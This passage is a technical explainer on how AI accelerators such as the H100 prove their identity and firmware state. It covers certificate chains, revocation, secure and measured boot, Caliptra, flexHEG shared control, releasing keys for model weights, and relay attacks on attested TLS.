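The H100 has a permanent device identity key, which plays the same role as ITX's card identity key. The GPU derives its attestation key from a secret in the fuses and measurements of its firmware. When the measured firmware changes, the attestation key changes too, and the GPU certifies the new one with its device identity key. NVIDIA's chain has no counterpart to ITX's platform identity key.

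| Certificate | Key it certifies | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority | The root authority itself | The verifier's own copy |
| Model | The authority for the GPU model | The root authority | The driver |
| Provisioner | The authority that provisions the chips | The model authority | The driver |
| Device identity | The key in one GPU's fuses | The provisioner authority | The GPU |
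| Attestation | The key that signs the GPU's reports | The GPU, with its device identity key | The GPU |

The driver can safely supply the model and provisioner certificates, because a false one would fail the signature check. The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a chain fails unless it has exactly five certificates. The verifier also compares the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate with the one in the report.

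### How NVIDIA revokes a certificate

If an attacker extracts a GPU's key, the signatures in the GPU's certificate chain remain mathematically valid. NVIDIA therefore runs an online service that reports whether the company has withdrawn a certificate. According to NVIDIA's *Releases* page, the service started with the H100 in July 2023 and added NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs over NVLink, in August 2024.

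For each certificate in the chain, the verifier sends a request using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The service returns a signed response that gives the certificate's status as "good", "revoked" or "unknown" and the period for which the response is valid. The example response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* dates from 11 September 2024 and is valid for exactly one day.

These messages may pass through a hostile host, which could save a "good" answer and replay it after NVIDIA has revoked the certificate. An answer valid for one day could be replayed for a day at most. The verifier can prevent replay entirely by including a nonce in its request and rejecting any answer that does not return it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the list of results that its verification software returns, has separate entries for the nonce and for the signature on the answer. The sample command in the API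 documentation switches off both checks, so it is useful for seeing the format but unsuitable for a real verifier.

A host can also block the request. A verifier that treats a missing answer as "good" would then accept a revoked GPU. NVIDIA's remote attestation service instead returns an error and an empty result if it cannot reach the revocation service.

If any certificate in a GPU's chain has been revoked, NVIDIA recommends that the customer stop using the GPU and replace it. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the verification result. The same revocation service covers the certificates for NVIDIA's lists of approved driver and firmware measurements. If NVIDIA revokes one of these, the customer can keep the GPU but has to install a different driver or firmware version.

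### What a valid certificate proves

A valid device identity certificate shows that NVIDIA has vouched that a particular key belongs to a genuine GPU of a certain model. Together with a signed report, it also lets the verifier check the GPU's state. NVIDIA's list of results includes the hardware model, a device identifier, the driver and firmware versions, and whether debugging is enabled. It does not include the GPU's owner, operator or location.

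A stolen GPU therefore passes every check until NVIDIA learns of the theft and revokes its certificate. Similarly, a customer who pays for GPUs in Germany receives an equally valid certificate chain if the provider runs the job in another country.

The certificate also cannot show that the private key is still only in the chip. If someone has copied the key out, both the real GPU and a device using the copy will pass authentication. A verifier that keeps records might detect the same identity in two places at once, but one that handles each request separately would not.

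Buyers who want proof of ownership must add it themselves. They can record each GPU's identity on delivery and accept only the recorded GPUs. They could also issue their own certificates if the hardware accepts them. BlueField-3 has additional slots for customers' certificate chains, but NVIDIA says its external roots of trust, which are separate security chips, support only attestation certificates that lead back to an NVIDIA root.

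The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data centre hardware, is drafting a common procedure for issuing identity certificates to devices. The draft excludes revocation, so owners would need another way to withdraw a certificate when they sell a device.

### The power of the manufacturer

All of this depends on the manufacturer's honesty. Suppose NVIDIA, or someone with access to its signing keys, generated a key pair on an ordinary server and signed a device identity certificate for it. Software with that private key could then certify an attestation key and sign a report containing the measurements the verifier expects. The verifier would find a valid signature at every step and might release a model to software posing as a GPU. The attacker would also have to put this software in place of the real GPU, which a hostile host can do.

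ITX does not solve this problem. Graphcore could not impersonate a particular real chip, because it would not know that chip's secrets, but it could still certify keys for chips that do not exist.

The ability to certify devices may also extend beyond a company's headquarters. According to NVIDIA's documentation for the switch trays in its racks, the company keeps an intermediate authority at headquarters, while lower-level authorities, several for each manufacturing site, certify the devices directly. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* page lists four of these lower-level authorities for one type of tray. Someone who gained control of one could certify fakes, but NVIDIA could revoke that authority's certificate without replacing the root. The H100's provisioner certificate has the same position in its chain as the certificates of these lower-level authorities.

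A government could order a manufacturer to sign a false certificate or hand over a signing key, and could forbid it to tell anyone. The false certificate would have a valid signature, so customers could not detect it by checking signatures. Trusting a certificate therefore also involves trusting the courts and security services of the manufacturer's country.

The manufacturer can also use revocation against legitimate owners. If NVIDIA revoked a GPU's certificate, the GPU could still compute, because only the verifier checks the certificate. But customers who require attestation would no longer send it confidential data. Revoking a provisioner certificate would do the same to every GPU beneath it, which could shut a cloud company out of the market for confidential computing.

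NVIDIA controls access to the revocation service too. It announced in a notice to users that its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025. Companies need a commercial licence to include its attestation software in a paid service. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps revocation data and reference values on the customer's premises for sites without an internet connection. Trust Outpost removes the need for a constant connection, but customers can get it only by agreement with NVIDIA.

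Using another company's verifier may not make the check much more independent of the chip's maker. When a customer asks Intel's Trust Authority to check a CPU and an NVIDIA GPU together, Intel checks the evidence from its own CPU but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, which judges it.

### Shared control: the flexHEG proposal

Dependence on one company is an even greater problem for international agreements on AI, since rival governments are unlikely to trust the same manufacturer. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal for chips that could check or enforce such agreements, for example by limiting the computation in a training run. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic design in which each accelerator would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor that controls all data going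 in and out. The processor's design would be public, and no single party could change its firmware.

An update would need valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* authorised parties, instead of one manufacturer's signature. With five parties and a threshold of three, two parties acting together could not install malicious firmware. Any *n* − *k* + 1 parties, or three in this example, could block an update by refusing to sign. Raising the threshold to four would protect better against malicious firmware, but any two parties could then block an urgent security repair.

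*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests different signature thresholds for different changes. A new version of the whole system might need a large majority, while a small adjustment within agreed limits might need fewer signatures. An update could also change the list of authorised parties.

Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the factory followed it, so Petrie and Aarne propose that auditors scan randomly selected chips and compare them with the design. Each device could also contain three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree, so that one compromised processor could not decide the outcome alone. The enclosure could supply the secret key through a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from measurements of a physical object. Opening the enclosure would change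 the measurements and destroy the key.

The quorum would have considerable power. In some versions of flexHEG, an accelerator stops working unless it receives a new licence or update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Petrie and colleagues suggest that, to prevent the parties from imposing ever stricter rules, owners could always return to a permanently approved version with minimal restrictions, such as a limit on cluster size. Petrie and Aarne point out that if that version had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

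Shared control of firmware would also not be enough to prevent false identities, because a manufacturer that was the only issuer of identity certificates could still certify a key held by ordinary software. Certificates would need shared control too, with verifiers accepting a chip only if several independent authorities had certified its key. Those authorities would need their own evidence that the key was in a genuine chip, so they would have to be present during manufacturing or inspect the finished devices. Petrie and colleagues call for supply chain monitoring that satisfies all parties, with measures such as random inspections, but leave the details to later work.

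FlexHEG was still at the research stage in April 2025. The 2024 report mentions a proof of concept that was made from standard components for less than $5,000 per unit and was not intended to meet all the security requirements. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne outlined a $10 million to $100 million development programme aimed at large-scale deployment by 2027.

Adding the processor to the accelerator itself would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older accelerators stop being useful for the most advanced AI. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, the change would not be complete before about the end of 2028. They therefore consider the network card the most promising component for outside developers to modify. Large-scale deployment would still require cooperation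 from the chip designers or data centre operators who manage these cards.

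## How the chip protects and checks its firmware

An accelerator can check its firmware in two ways each time it starts. In secure boot, the chip runs only code that has a valid signature. In measured boot, it records a hash of everything it runs.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot begins with a program in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after the chip is made. The boot ROM loads the first piece of replaceable firmware and checks the manufacturer's signature on it. The chip also stores the public key for this check, or a hash of it. If the signature is invalid, the chip stops. Otherwise, the ROM starts the firmware, which checks the next piece in the same way.

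With secure boot alone, a remote customer cannot tell which of the manufacturer's signed firmware versions the chip is running, and the version could be an old one with a known flaw.

With measured boot alone, the chip would run malicious firmware and record its hash. A careful customer would notice the unknown hash and send no data, but the firmware would already be running, and customers who did not check would have no protection. Chips need both methods because secure boot lets only the manufacturer's releases run, and measured boot shows which release is running.

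Code that the chip already trusts measures each component before it starts and stores the result in a protected register. One register can cover several components if the chip "extends" it each time:

new value = H(old value || hash of component)

The symbol || joins the two values end to end. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to an arbitrary value.

In a toy version, let H(n) be the remainder when n² is divided by 97. The register starts at 00, the bootloader's hash is 12 and the main firmware's hash is 20.

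1. The boot ROM measures the bootloader. 0012² is 144, which leaves a remainder of 47.
2. The bootloader measures the main firmware. 4720² is 22,278,400, which leaves a remainder of 22.

A verifier that has both hashes can repeat the calculation and should also get 22. If an attacker replaces the bootloader with one whose hash is 31, the register becomes 88 and then 49. The false bootloader could keep extending the register with further values until the register reached 22, but this would take far too long with a real hash function. The order also matters, because the same two components in reverse give 73.

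### How the H100 starts

NVIDIA has published overviews of the H100's security but no detailed specification. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the start-up sequence by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver, observing its exchanges with the GPU, and comparing the results with patents and a post by an NVIDIA engineer on the company's developer forum. They could see what the driver sent to the GPU but not the firmware that receives it, which is secret.

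According to the forum post, trust passes from an external root-of-trust chip, if the board has one, to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), then to the GPU System Processor (GSP), and finally to SEC2, the security processor that guards the device identity key. The external chip, a Microchip CEC1736 controller, and the FSP's boot ROM both check the FSP's firmware.

The GSP manages the GPU, and its firmware comes with the driver rather than with the card, which makes updates easier. The driver delivers it as follows:

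1. The driver puts two files, a small starter program and the main firmware, into unprotected host memory.
2. It sends the FSP the starter program's address, together with hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the starter program and checks its signature.
4. The starter program runs on the GSP. It reserves GPU memory, copies the main firmware there and checks it.
5. The GSP starts the main firmware.

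The driver only delivers the firmware. If it or the hypervisor changes the firmware, the signature no longer matches. The GPU needs to copy the file from host memory before checking it, because otherwise the hypervisor could swap the file between the check and the copy. The FSP must also compare the public keys it receives with a value inside the GPU, or an attacker could sign malicious firmware and send the matching key with it. Outsiders cannot observe this comparison. A hostile host can still prevent the GPU from starting by withholding the firmware.

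| Component | What it checks | Basis for this account |
|---|---|---|
| External root of trust, if present | The FSP's firmware | Forum post |
| FSP | Its own firmware and the GSP's starter program | Forum post and driver code |
| GSP starter program | The GSP's main firmware | Driver code |
| SEC2 | Commands and data from the CVM while the GPU is running | Patents and observation of the driver |

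The last step of the sequence is the least certain. According to the forum post, the GSP starts SEC2, but the handover takes place inside the GPU. In NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 handles attestation and sets up confidential mode, while in a company talk the FSP was said to do both. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but it would matter when judging how much damage a bug in one of them could do. The driver code also suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, so the H100's sequence may not apply to newer GPUs.

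### Roots of trust on the chip and on the board

NVIDIA (2025) calls a separate security chip an external root of trust and one inside the processor an internal root of trust. An external chip can check a processor's firmware before letting the processor start. Board makers can add one to an existing design and switch to a newer model later. For example, Microchip sells an external controller, the TS1800, that supports signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, and board makers can adopt it without waiting for a new GPU.

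According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source internal root of trust, a physical attacker with reasonable skill can bypass an external root-of-trust chip by inserting a device into the connection to the flash memory. The device could supply genuine firmware when the external chip checks it and altered firmware when the processor loads it. The separate root-of-trust chip in the ITX prototype had a similar weakness.

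An internal root of trust is much harder for an attacker to reach than an external one, but nobody can replace it after production, and a mistake in its ROM is permanent. On an H100 with both, an attacker who tampers with the board's wiring still has to get past the check in the FSP's ROM.

### Caliptra

Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established Caliptra in 2022, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). Caliptra is a complete design for an internal root of trust, including circuits and firmware, that any company can build into its chips. CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open-source hardware, maintains it. The complete version has about 1.64 million logic gates, which is very few for a chip the size of an accelerator, and about 62% of them are for cryptography and key storage.

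Caliptra can work in two modes, but version 1 has only passive mode, in which it checks its own firmware, stores measurements of the chip's other firmware and signs reports about them. Passive mode does not prevent the rest of the chip from running unsigned code, so the chip's designer must provide secure boot separately. Caliptra's ROM can store at most eight measurements before its main firmware starts. If the chip submits more, attestation must stay off until the next full restart, because the record would be incomplete.

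Caliptra version 2 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra also handles secure boot and recovery for the rest of the chip. A second processor runs the chip maker's firmware. Caliptra loads this firmware into memory that the second processor cannot yet access, checks its hash against a signed list, and lets it run only if the hash matches.

Data centres often update firmware without a restart. If a chip goes from version A to B to C, and B turns out to have a serious flaw, a record of the current version would show only C, although an attacker may have used B to tamper with other parts of the chip. Caliptra keeps one register for the current version and another that it extends with the hash of every version since the last full restart. The second register shows that the chip ran B, and even malicious code in B could not remove its hash.

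Caliptra also lets the chip's owner burn a hash of its own public key into the fuses, after which Caliptra's firmware needs both the manufacturer's signature and the owner's. A cloud company could thus block firmware that a government had forced the manufacturer to sign. It could not stop the manufacturer from certifying a fake device, because that certificate doesn't depend on the owner's key.

The newest version in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* is 2.1. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the circuit design for version 2.1 in October 2025. Its new functions include key management for self-encrypting storage drives. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for an October 2026 conference includes talks on version 2.2, which can also load firmware over USB.

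Finding out which accelerators contain Caliptra is harder. In Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon*, a Google representative says the company is building Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers of GPUs and other processors, but does not name a product. AMD co-founded the project but does not mention Caliptra when describing the root of trust inside its MI455X accelerator. NVIDIA uses its own design in the H100. Axiado documents a chip with Caliptra, but that chip is a controller for server boards. A buyer who wants an accelerator with Caliptra would have to ask the manufacturer to confirm that it is included.

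### Old versions, damaged firmware and debug ports

Caliptra's public specification shows how a chip can handle problems that a signature check does not solve, such as rollback (reinstalling old firmware with a known flaw). Caliptra stores the minimum version number in fuses and compares it with a security version number in the signed part of each firmware image. Fuses can be set only once, so the minimum can only rise.

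The manufacturer raises the security version number for serious security fixes but not for ordinary ones, so owners can still return to an earlier version if an ordinary update causes trouble. In the Caliptra project's list of releases, all versions from 1.0 to 2.1 have the number 0, so a manufacturer that kept these numbers would not block any of them. Another fuse turns off rollback protection for boards where an external root of trust provides it. Caliptra includes this setting in its measurements, so a verifier can detect it.

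Firmware can also be damaged, for instance by a power failure during an update. Caliptra checks its firmware at every start and reports a failure to the rest of the chip. In subsystem mode, the server's management controller can then send a new copy. Caliptra checks the signature on this copy too, so a compromised management controller can withhold firmware but cannot install its own. Rollback protection can prevent recovery. If the minimum security version number is 6 and the only backup copy has number 5, the chip will reject it.

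Engineers use a debug port to stop a chip's processor and inspect its memory. An attacker could use the same access to steal keys, so Caliptra locks the port on finished chips. If an authorised person unlocks it to investigate a fault, the hardware first erases the stored keys and replaces the device secret with a publicly known test value. The real secret returns only after a full restart with the port locked. The debug state also affects the keys that Caliptra derives and appears in its certificates, so an unlocked chip cannot pass for a locked one.

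The host might also interfere with a running GPU through its control registers, which hold settings that firmware and drivers use. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's main register area, about 4.2 million positions, from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the positions returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented most of its registers, and the researchers have asked it why these remain visible.

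### Post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key in the signature methods that most chips use today. Its owner could then sign malicious firmware as the manufacturer. The code that checks the first signature is in ROM, so a manufacturer cannot add a new method to chips it has already sold. Designers therefore have to include post-quantum signatures, which should withstand such computers, years before they are needed.

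Caliptra can require one of two post-quantum signatures in addition to ECDSA, a conventional method. An attacker would have to forge both.

| Method | Public key | Signature | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | A large quantum computer could break it |
| LMS | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | Each key can sign only 32,768 times |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Much larger keys and signatures |

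LMS relies only on a hash function. Each LMS key consists of many smaller keys, and the manufacturer may use each of these only once, so it must carefully record which ones it has used. A chip can accept up to 32 LMS keys from its manufacturer, which is enough for about a million signatures, while ML-DSA has no such limit on signatures.

Caliptra uses a circuit called Adams Bridge for ML-DSA, and the circuit's first version only partly protected secret keys against measurements of its power consumption. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) cites a practical power-analysis study of this version by Karabulut and Azarderakhsh and a review of its design by Saarinen. The second version, in Caliptra 2.1, has more countermeasures. The weakness affects the keys a chip uses to sign its own reports, but not the firmware check, which uses only public keys.

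### Bugs in signed firmware

A signature shows who approved the firmware, but the approver may have missed a bug. Caliptra has had more scrutiny than most designs. Its circuits, ROM and firmware have been audited under an Open Compute Project review programme, according to CHIPS Alliance's project slides, *Caliptra* (2025). Bryankel adds that outside firms use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit has certain properties.

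These reviews missed some security problems. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the code of three open-source roots of trust, using a description of each project's security rules. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security problems, 37 of them in Caliptra's main firmware. Different scans sometimes found the same bug, so the number of separate bugs is smaller. Some findings concerned missing safeguards, which an attacker could exploit only with additional means, and the researchers did not attack any real chips.

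In another test, the tool used with the best model found 17 of 34 security bugs that Caliptra's developers had fixed after March 2026, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that code is safe.

Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Rust does not prevent faulty permission or signature checks, or checks that an attacker could evade by changing data at the right moment. 15 of the 34 known bugs involved these flaws. In one earlier case, the firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was allowed to give them, which could have let ordinary software on the chip read or write memory at arbitrary addresses.

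Other findings concerned protection against glitching. OpenTitan, another of the three projects, protects its firmware, for example, by representing "true" and "false" as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4 instead of 1 and 0. An attacker who wants to turn one into the other has to flip eight particular bits instead of one.

Measured boot doesn't reveal an unknown bug, because the firmware's hash is on the approved list. Once somebody finds the bug, the manufacturer can publish a repaired version, and owners can raise the minimum version number. None of this helps if the bug is in the ROM or the circuits, because every chip already sold will keep it.

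### Stolen signing keys

An attacker with the manufacturer's firmware-signing key doesn't need a bug. The chip will accept any firmware that the attacker signs.

NVIDIA has had signing keys stolen before, although not the ones for this firmware. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into the company and later published some of the stolen data, including two certificates with the private keys for signing Windows software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers with such signatures so that old hardware would keep working. Within days, criminals were using the keys to make malware look like NVIDIA software.

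The stolen keys were for signing Windows drivers and programs. No public evidence shows that the thieves also obtained the keys NVIDIA uses to sign GPU firmware or certify chips. Malware signed with the stolen keys could help an attacker take over a Windows host, but NVIDIA designed the H100 on the assumption that the host is hostile.

If a firmware-signing key leaked, every chip that accepts the key would boot malicious firmware signed with it. Measured boot would still help, because the boot ROM records the firmware's hash before the firmware starts. That hash would not be on the verifier's list unless the attacker could also forge the list, which NVIDIA protects with separate certificates. Customers who do not check attestation reports would have no warning.

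Caliptra lets the manufacturer prepare for such a theft. A chip can recognise up to four ECDSA keys and four ML-DSA keys from its manufacturer, and it has fuses that permanently disable individual keys. After a theft, the manufacturer would sign its firmware with the next key, and owners would install the new version and burn the fuse for the stolen key. Each chip would accept the thief's firmware until its owner had done this. On chips that also require the owner's signature, the thief would need the owner's key as well.

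## How an accelerator proves its identity and state

Secure boot and measured boot happen inside the chip, where the customer can't observe them, so the customer needs attestation to find out what an accelerator is running. A verifier evaluates the accelerator's report, and it can be a program in the customer's own CVM or a service elsewhere. Either way, the report passes through a host that may be hostile, so the verifier has to check everything it receives.

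### One attestation, step by step

Besides its revocation service, NVIDIA runs an online service that supplies reference values and another that can carry out the whole check for the customer. An attestation of an H100 has six steps:

1. The verifier picks a nonce, such as 83514, and the driver passes it to the GPU. Without a nonce, the host could change the firmware and replay an older report.
2. The verifier fetches and checks the GPU's certificate chain. If it skipped this step, any program could pose as a GPU.
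3. The verifier asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. Otherwise it would keep accepting a GPU whose key somebody had extracted. Waiting for the certificates to expire is no alternative. In a sample result from Intel, the expiry date for the GPU's chain is the last day of the year 9999.
4. The GPU returns the signed report. The verifier checks the signature and looks for 83514 in the report. Without the signature check, the host could replace the measurements on the way.
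5. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions in the report and fetches NVIDIA's reference values for those versions. They come in two signed files called reference integrity manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier must check these signatures too, or the host could supply a file that lists the hash of malicious firmware as correct.
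6. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. If it left this out, it would know only that a real GPU had recently signed something.

The GPU accepts no confidential work until software in the CVM sets it to a "ready" state, which should happen only after a successful check. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes tests of H100s on Google Cloud by CENSUS, a Greek security company. The testers had to set the GPU to ready after every restart, and noticed that the ready state does not appear in the GPU's report. A remote customer therefore cannot tell from the report whether the CVM did the check before it set the GPU to ready.

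### What the report contains

The H100 has 64 protected slots for storing measurements. Each slot belongs to a particular part of the GPU's firmware, which can extend the stored value but not overwrite it. The report contains these measurements, the nonce and the identifiers of the driver and VBIOS, and the GPU signs all of it. According to CENSUS, the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU.

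NVIDIA's engineers chose to measure only the registers that matter most for security and that show whether the GPU has finished setting up confidential mode. Ideally, they would have measured every register and all of the GPU's memory, but that would mean hashing tens of gigabytes, and nobody could publish a reference value for the result because the contents change with every job. If an attacker managed to change an unmeasured register, the report would not show it.

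The GPU records some measurements that have no reference value, such as security events, errors and user-chosen settings, so the CVM has to check these against what was intended. The report also shows whether the GPU is in a developer mode, which turns the performance counters back on.

The GPU's attestation report contains the driver's version and hashes of the firmware the driver delivered, but no hash of the driver itself. CENSUS points out that a malicious driver could interfere with the session keys while the GPU runs valid firmware and signs a valid report. The driver runs in the CVM, so the evidence for it must come from the CPU. The CPU's attestation report contains hashes of the CVM's first firmware and of the software that starts afterwards. The CVM also has to check the driver files on its disk, for instance with a Linux function that compares each disk block with a stored hash.

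A model owner therefore needs reference values for the CVM as well, and these can be harder to get than the GPU's. CENSUS tried to work them out independently by building a system image from Ubuntu Linux, predicting its measurements and comparing them with those in the CPU's report. At least one register matched exactly. CENSUS could also reproduce the measurement of the CVM's first firmware with a tool from Google, but Google does not publish that firmware's source code. Outsiders could not reproduce the measurement of Intel's TDX module, the software that shields the CVM from the hypervisor, so they had to trust Intel's value. GPU customers must likewise trust NVIDIA's values, because its firmware is secret.

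### Who does the checking

| Verifier | Who judges the GPU's report | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's local verifier | A program in the CVM | The CVM and the program, and NVIDIA for reference values and revocation |
| NVIDIA's remote service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, for the verdict too |
| Intel Trust Authority | NVIDIA, at Intel's request | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Intel Trust Authority with a local NVIDIA verifier | A verifier that Intel Trust Authority uses in place of NVIDIA's service | Intel, and NVIDIA for reference values and revocation |

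The local verifier is open source, so customers can read what it checks. It suits a customer who built the CVM. A model owner who sends weights to somebody else's CVM can't rely on it alone, because the CVM's builder could have installed a verifier that always reports success. The owner must first use the CPU's report to confirm that the CVM contains the genuine verifier.

A remote service returns its result in a signed token, which the recipient can check without understanding GPU measurements. Intel's service can check up to eight GPUs in one request and adds a single overall result. It depends on NVIDIA's service, and if that is slow or down, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token. The nonce may also expire during a long delay. Returning an error is the safe way to fail, but it can keep a job from starting.

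CENSUS warns against accepting such a token without comparing it with the evidence that went in, because doing so in effect makes the service, rather than the hardware, the root of trust. A non-malicious bug that CENSUS found during the tests and reported to Intel shows that a service's verdict can be wrong. CENSUS adds that Intel can derive the private key that certifies its CPUs' attestation keys, and could therefore sign an altered CPU report that passes every check, though CENSUS considers this unlikely.

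An independent verifier protects against mistakes and dishonesty in the comparison, but it still depends on NVIDIA to know what the right values are.

### When to release a key

A model owner who has stored encrypted weights with a cloud provider needs answers to four questions before releasing the decryption key. Intel's sample result for a Blackwell GPU has entries for three of them.

| Question | Entries in the sample result |
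|---|---|
| Is the GPU authentic? | Certificate chain valid, revocation status "good", report signature verified |
| Does it run approved firmware? | Measurements match, secure boot on, debugging off, driver 590.48.01, VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35 |
| Is the report fresh? | Nonce matches |
| May this machine have the key? | None |

NVIDIA cannot answer the last question, because anyone can rent an H100, and an attacker who does so gets a report that passes every check. The model owner has to decide on other grounds, such as the measurements of the CVM's software, a list of GPUs recorded on delivery, or a credential that the owner issued for this job.

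The release could then work as follows:

1. The CVM starts and asks the owner's key server for the decryption key. The server replies with a nonce.
2. The CVM generates a key pair. It requests a report from the CPU that includes the nonce and a hash of its new public key, and collects reports from the GPUs.
3. The server checks all the reports and asks the four questions about the CPU, the CVM and every GPU.
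4. If every answer is yes, the server encrypts the decryption key with the CVM's public key and sends it.
5. The CVM recovers the decryption key and passes the weights to the GPUs over encrypted connections.

A counterfeit GPU fails the authenticity check, a GPU with a driver that NVIDIA has withdrawn fails the firmware check, and a report from yesterday fails the freshness check. An H100 that the attacker has rented passes all three, and only the owner's permission rule stops it.

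CENSUS describes a similar key server for encrypted disks. Its main advantage is that the owner can refuse later requests, for example after discovering a firmware flaw. However, a CVM keeps any key it already has, and one that cannot reach the server cannot start its work. Alternatively, the CVM can generate the disk key itself and lock it to its own measurements with a virtual TPM, a software version of a standard security chip. This works without a network connection, but nobody outside can later withdraw the key. An owner who wants to keep control of the weights will probably prefer the server.

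### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Even if all four answers are yes, they may describe a different machine from the one that receives the key. In a relay attack, an attacker's server sits between the model owner and a genuine CVM. The owner sends the nonce 83514 to the attacker, who forwards it to the CVM and returns the CVM's report. The report is authentic, approved and fresh, but if nothing in it identifies the connection, the owner then sends the key to the attacker.

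In a substitution attack, a fake GPU inside the server presents a real GPU's report as its own. The driver defends against this by first setting up an encrypted session with the GPU, then fetching the report through that session.

In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the owner's connection to another machine with a genuine TEE. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces this to the way some protocols combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In these protocols, the server sends attestation evidence in place of its ordinary certificate, so the client learns that the other end is a TEE running certain software but not whose server it is. The paper reports diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on a draft internet standard.

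Reaching the wrong machine can be dangerous even if it runs the right software in a genuine TEE, because the attacker may own that machine and be able to open it up. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving who operates a server, treats diversion to another machine as a threat only when physical attacks on that machine are feasible.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) explains that a server that only relays encrypted traffic can do no harm, because the keys and the readable data stay inside the approved CVM. The attack works only if the connection ends at the attacker, so the report has to be tied to the connection. The CVM usually does this by putting information about the connection in a field of the CPU's report that it may fill in.

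In CENSUS's tests, the CVM generated a key pair and a certificate, and put the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the CPU's report. The client then accepted only a connection that used that certificate, and requested the GPU's attestation over that connection. This keeps an attacker out as long as the private key never leaves the CVM.

### The seven binding methods

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (2026), examined what happens when that assumption fails in protocols that perform attestation during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on keys. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. A later account, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues' *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), lists the seven things a CVM might put in its report and who uses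 them.

| Method | What the CVM puts in its report | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | An earlier design by Meta |
| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | – |
| 3 | A value derived from the client's first message | – |
| 4 | The server's public key | – |
| 5 | Methods 2 and 3 together | – |
| 6 | Methods 2 and 4 together | Edgeless Systems Contrast, Cocos AI, Meta's updated design, a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
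| 7 | Methods 2, 3 and 4 together | A draft internet standard |

The property tested is that if a client accepts evidence on a connection with key *x*, and the server produced that evidence on a connection with key *y*, then *x* and *y* must be equal. If the keys differ, the client and server are on separate connections, with somebody in between.

TLS derives several keys in turn, so the researchers tested the property at three levels. Level 1 concerns the secret from the Diffie-Hellman exchange, level 2 the key that protects the rest of the handshake, and level 3 the key that protects the data sent afterwards, such as a model owner's decryption key. The researchers found all seven methods insecure and concluded that attestation during the handshake may never reach level 3 by itself. They attributed this to timing, because the evidence refers to a server that the client has not yet authenticated.

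The toy Diffie-Hellman numbers from the first section show how such an attack works. The model owner picks 3 and sends 10, and the CVM picks 7 and sends 17. An attacker in the middle picks 8 and sends 16 to both. The owner and the attacker now share the secret 2, while the attacker and the CVM share the secret 18.

With method 1 or 2, the attacker only has to forward the nonce and the report. Method 4 is better because the owner expects the other end to sign the handshake with the private key that matches the public key in the report. The attacker wants to sign a handshake that contains 16 but does not have that key. If the attacker has obtained a copy, however, the signature is valid and the owner accepts the connection. Method 6 fails in the same way, because the attacker can also forward the nonce.

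Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI workloads, had this weakness, which received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel processors. According to the entry, an attacker must first extract the CVM's private TLS key, through physical access or by exploiting a leak in the processor.

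The severity of the flaw depends mostly on how hard it is to extract the key. Sardar and colleagues argue that there are easier ways to get it. An operator might supply the key from outside while the CVM is running, or the CVM might generate it from poor random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a fault that could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. Sardar and colleagues do not claim that anyone has used this fault against attested TLS.

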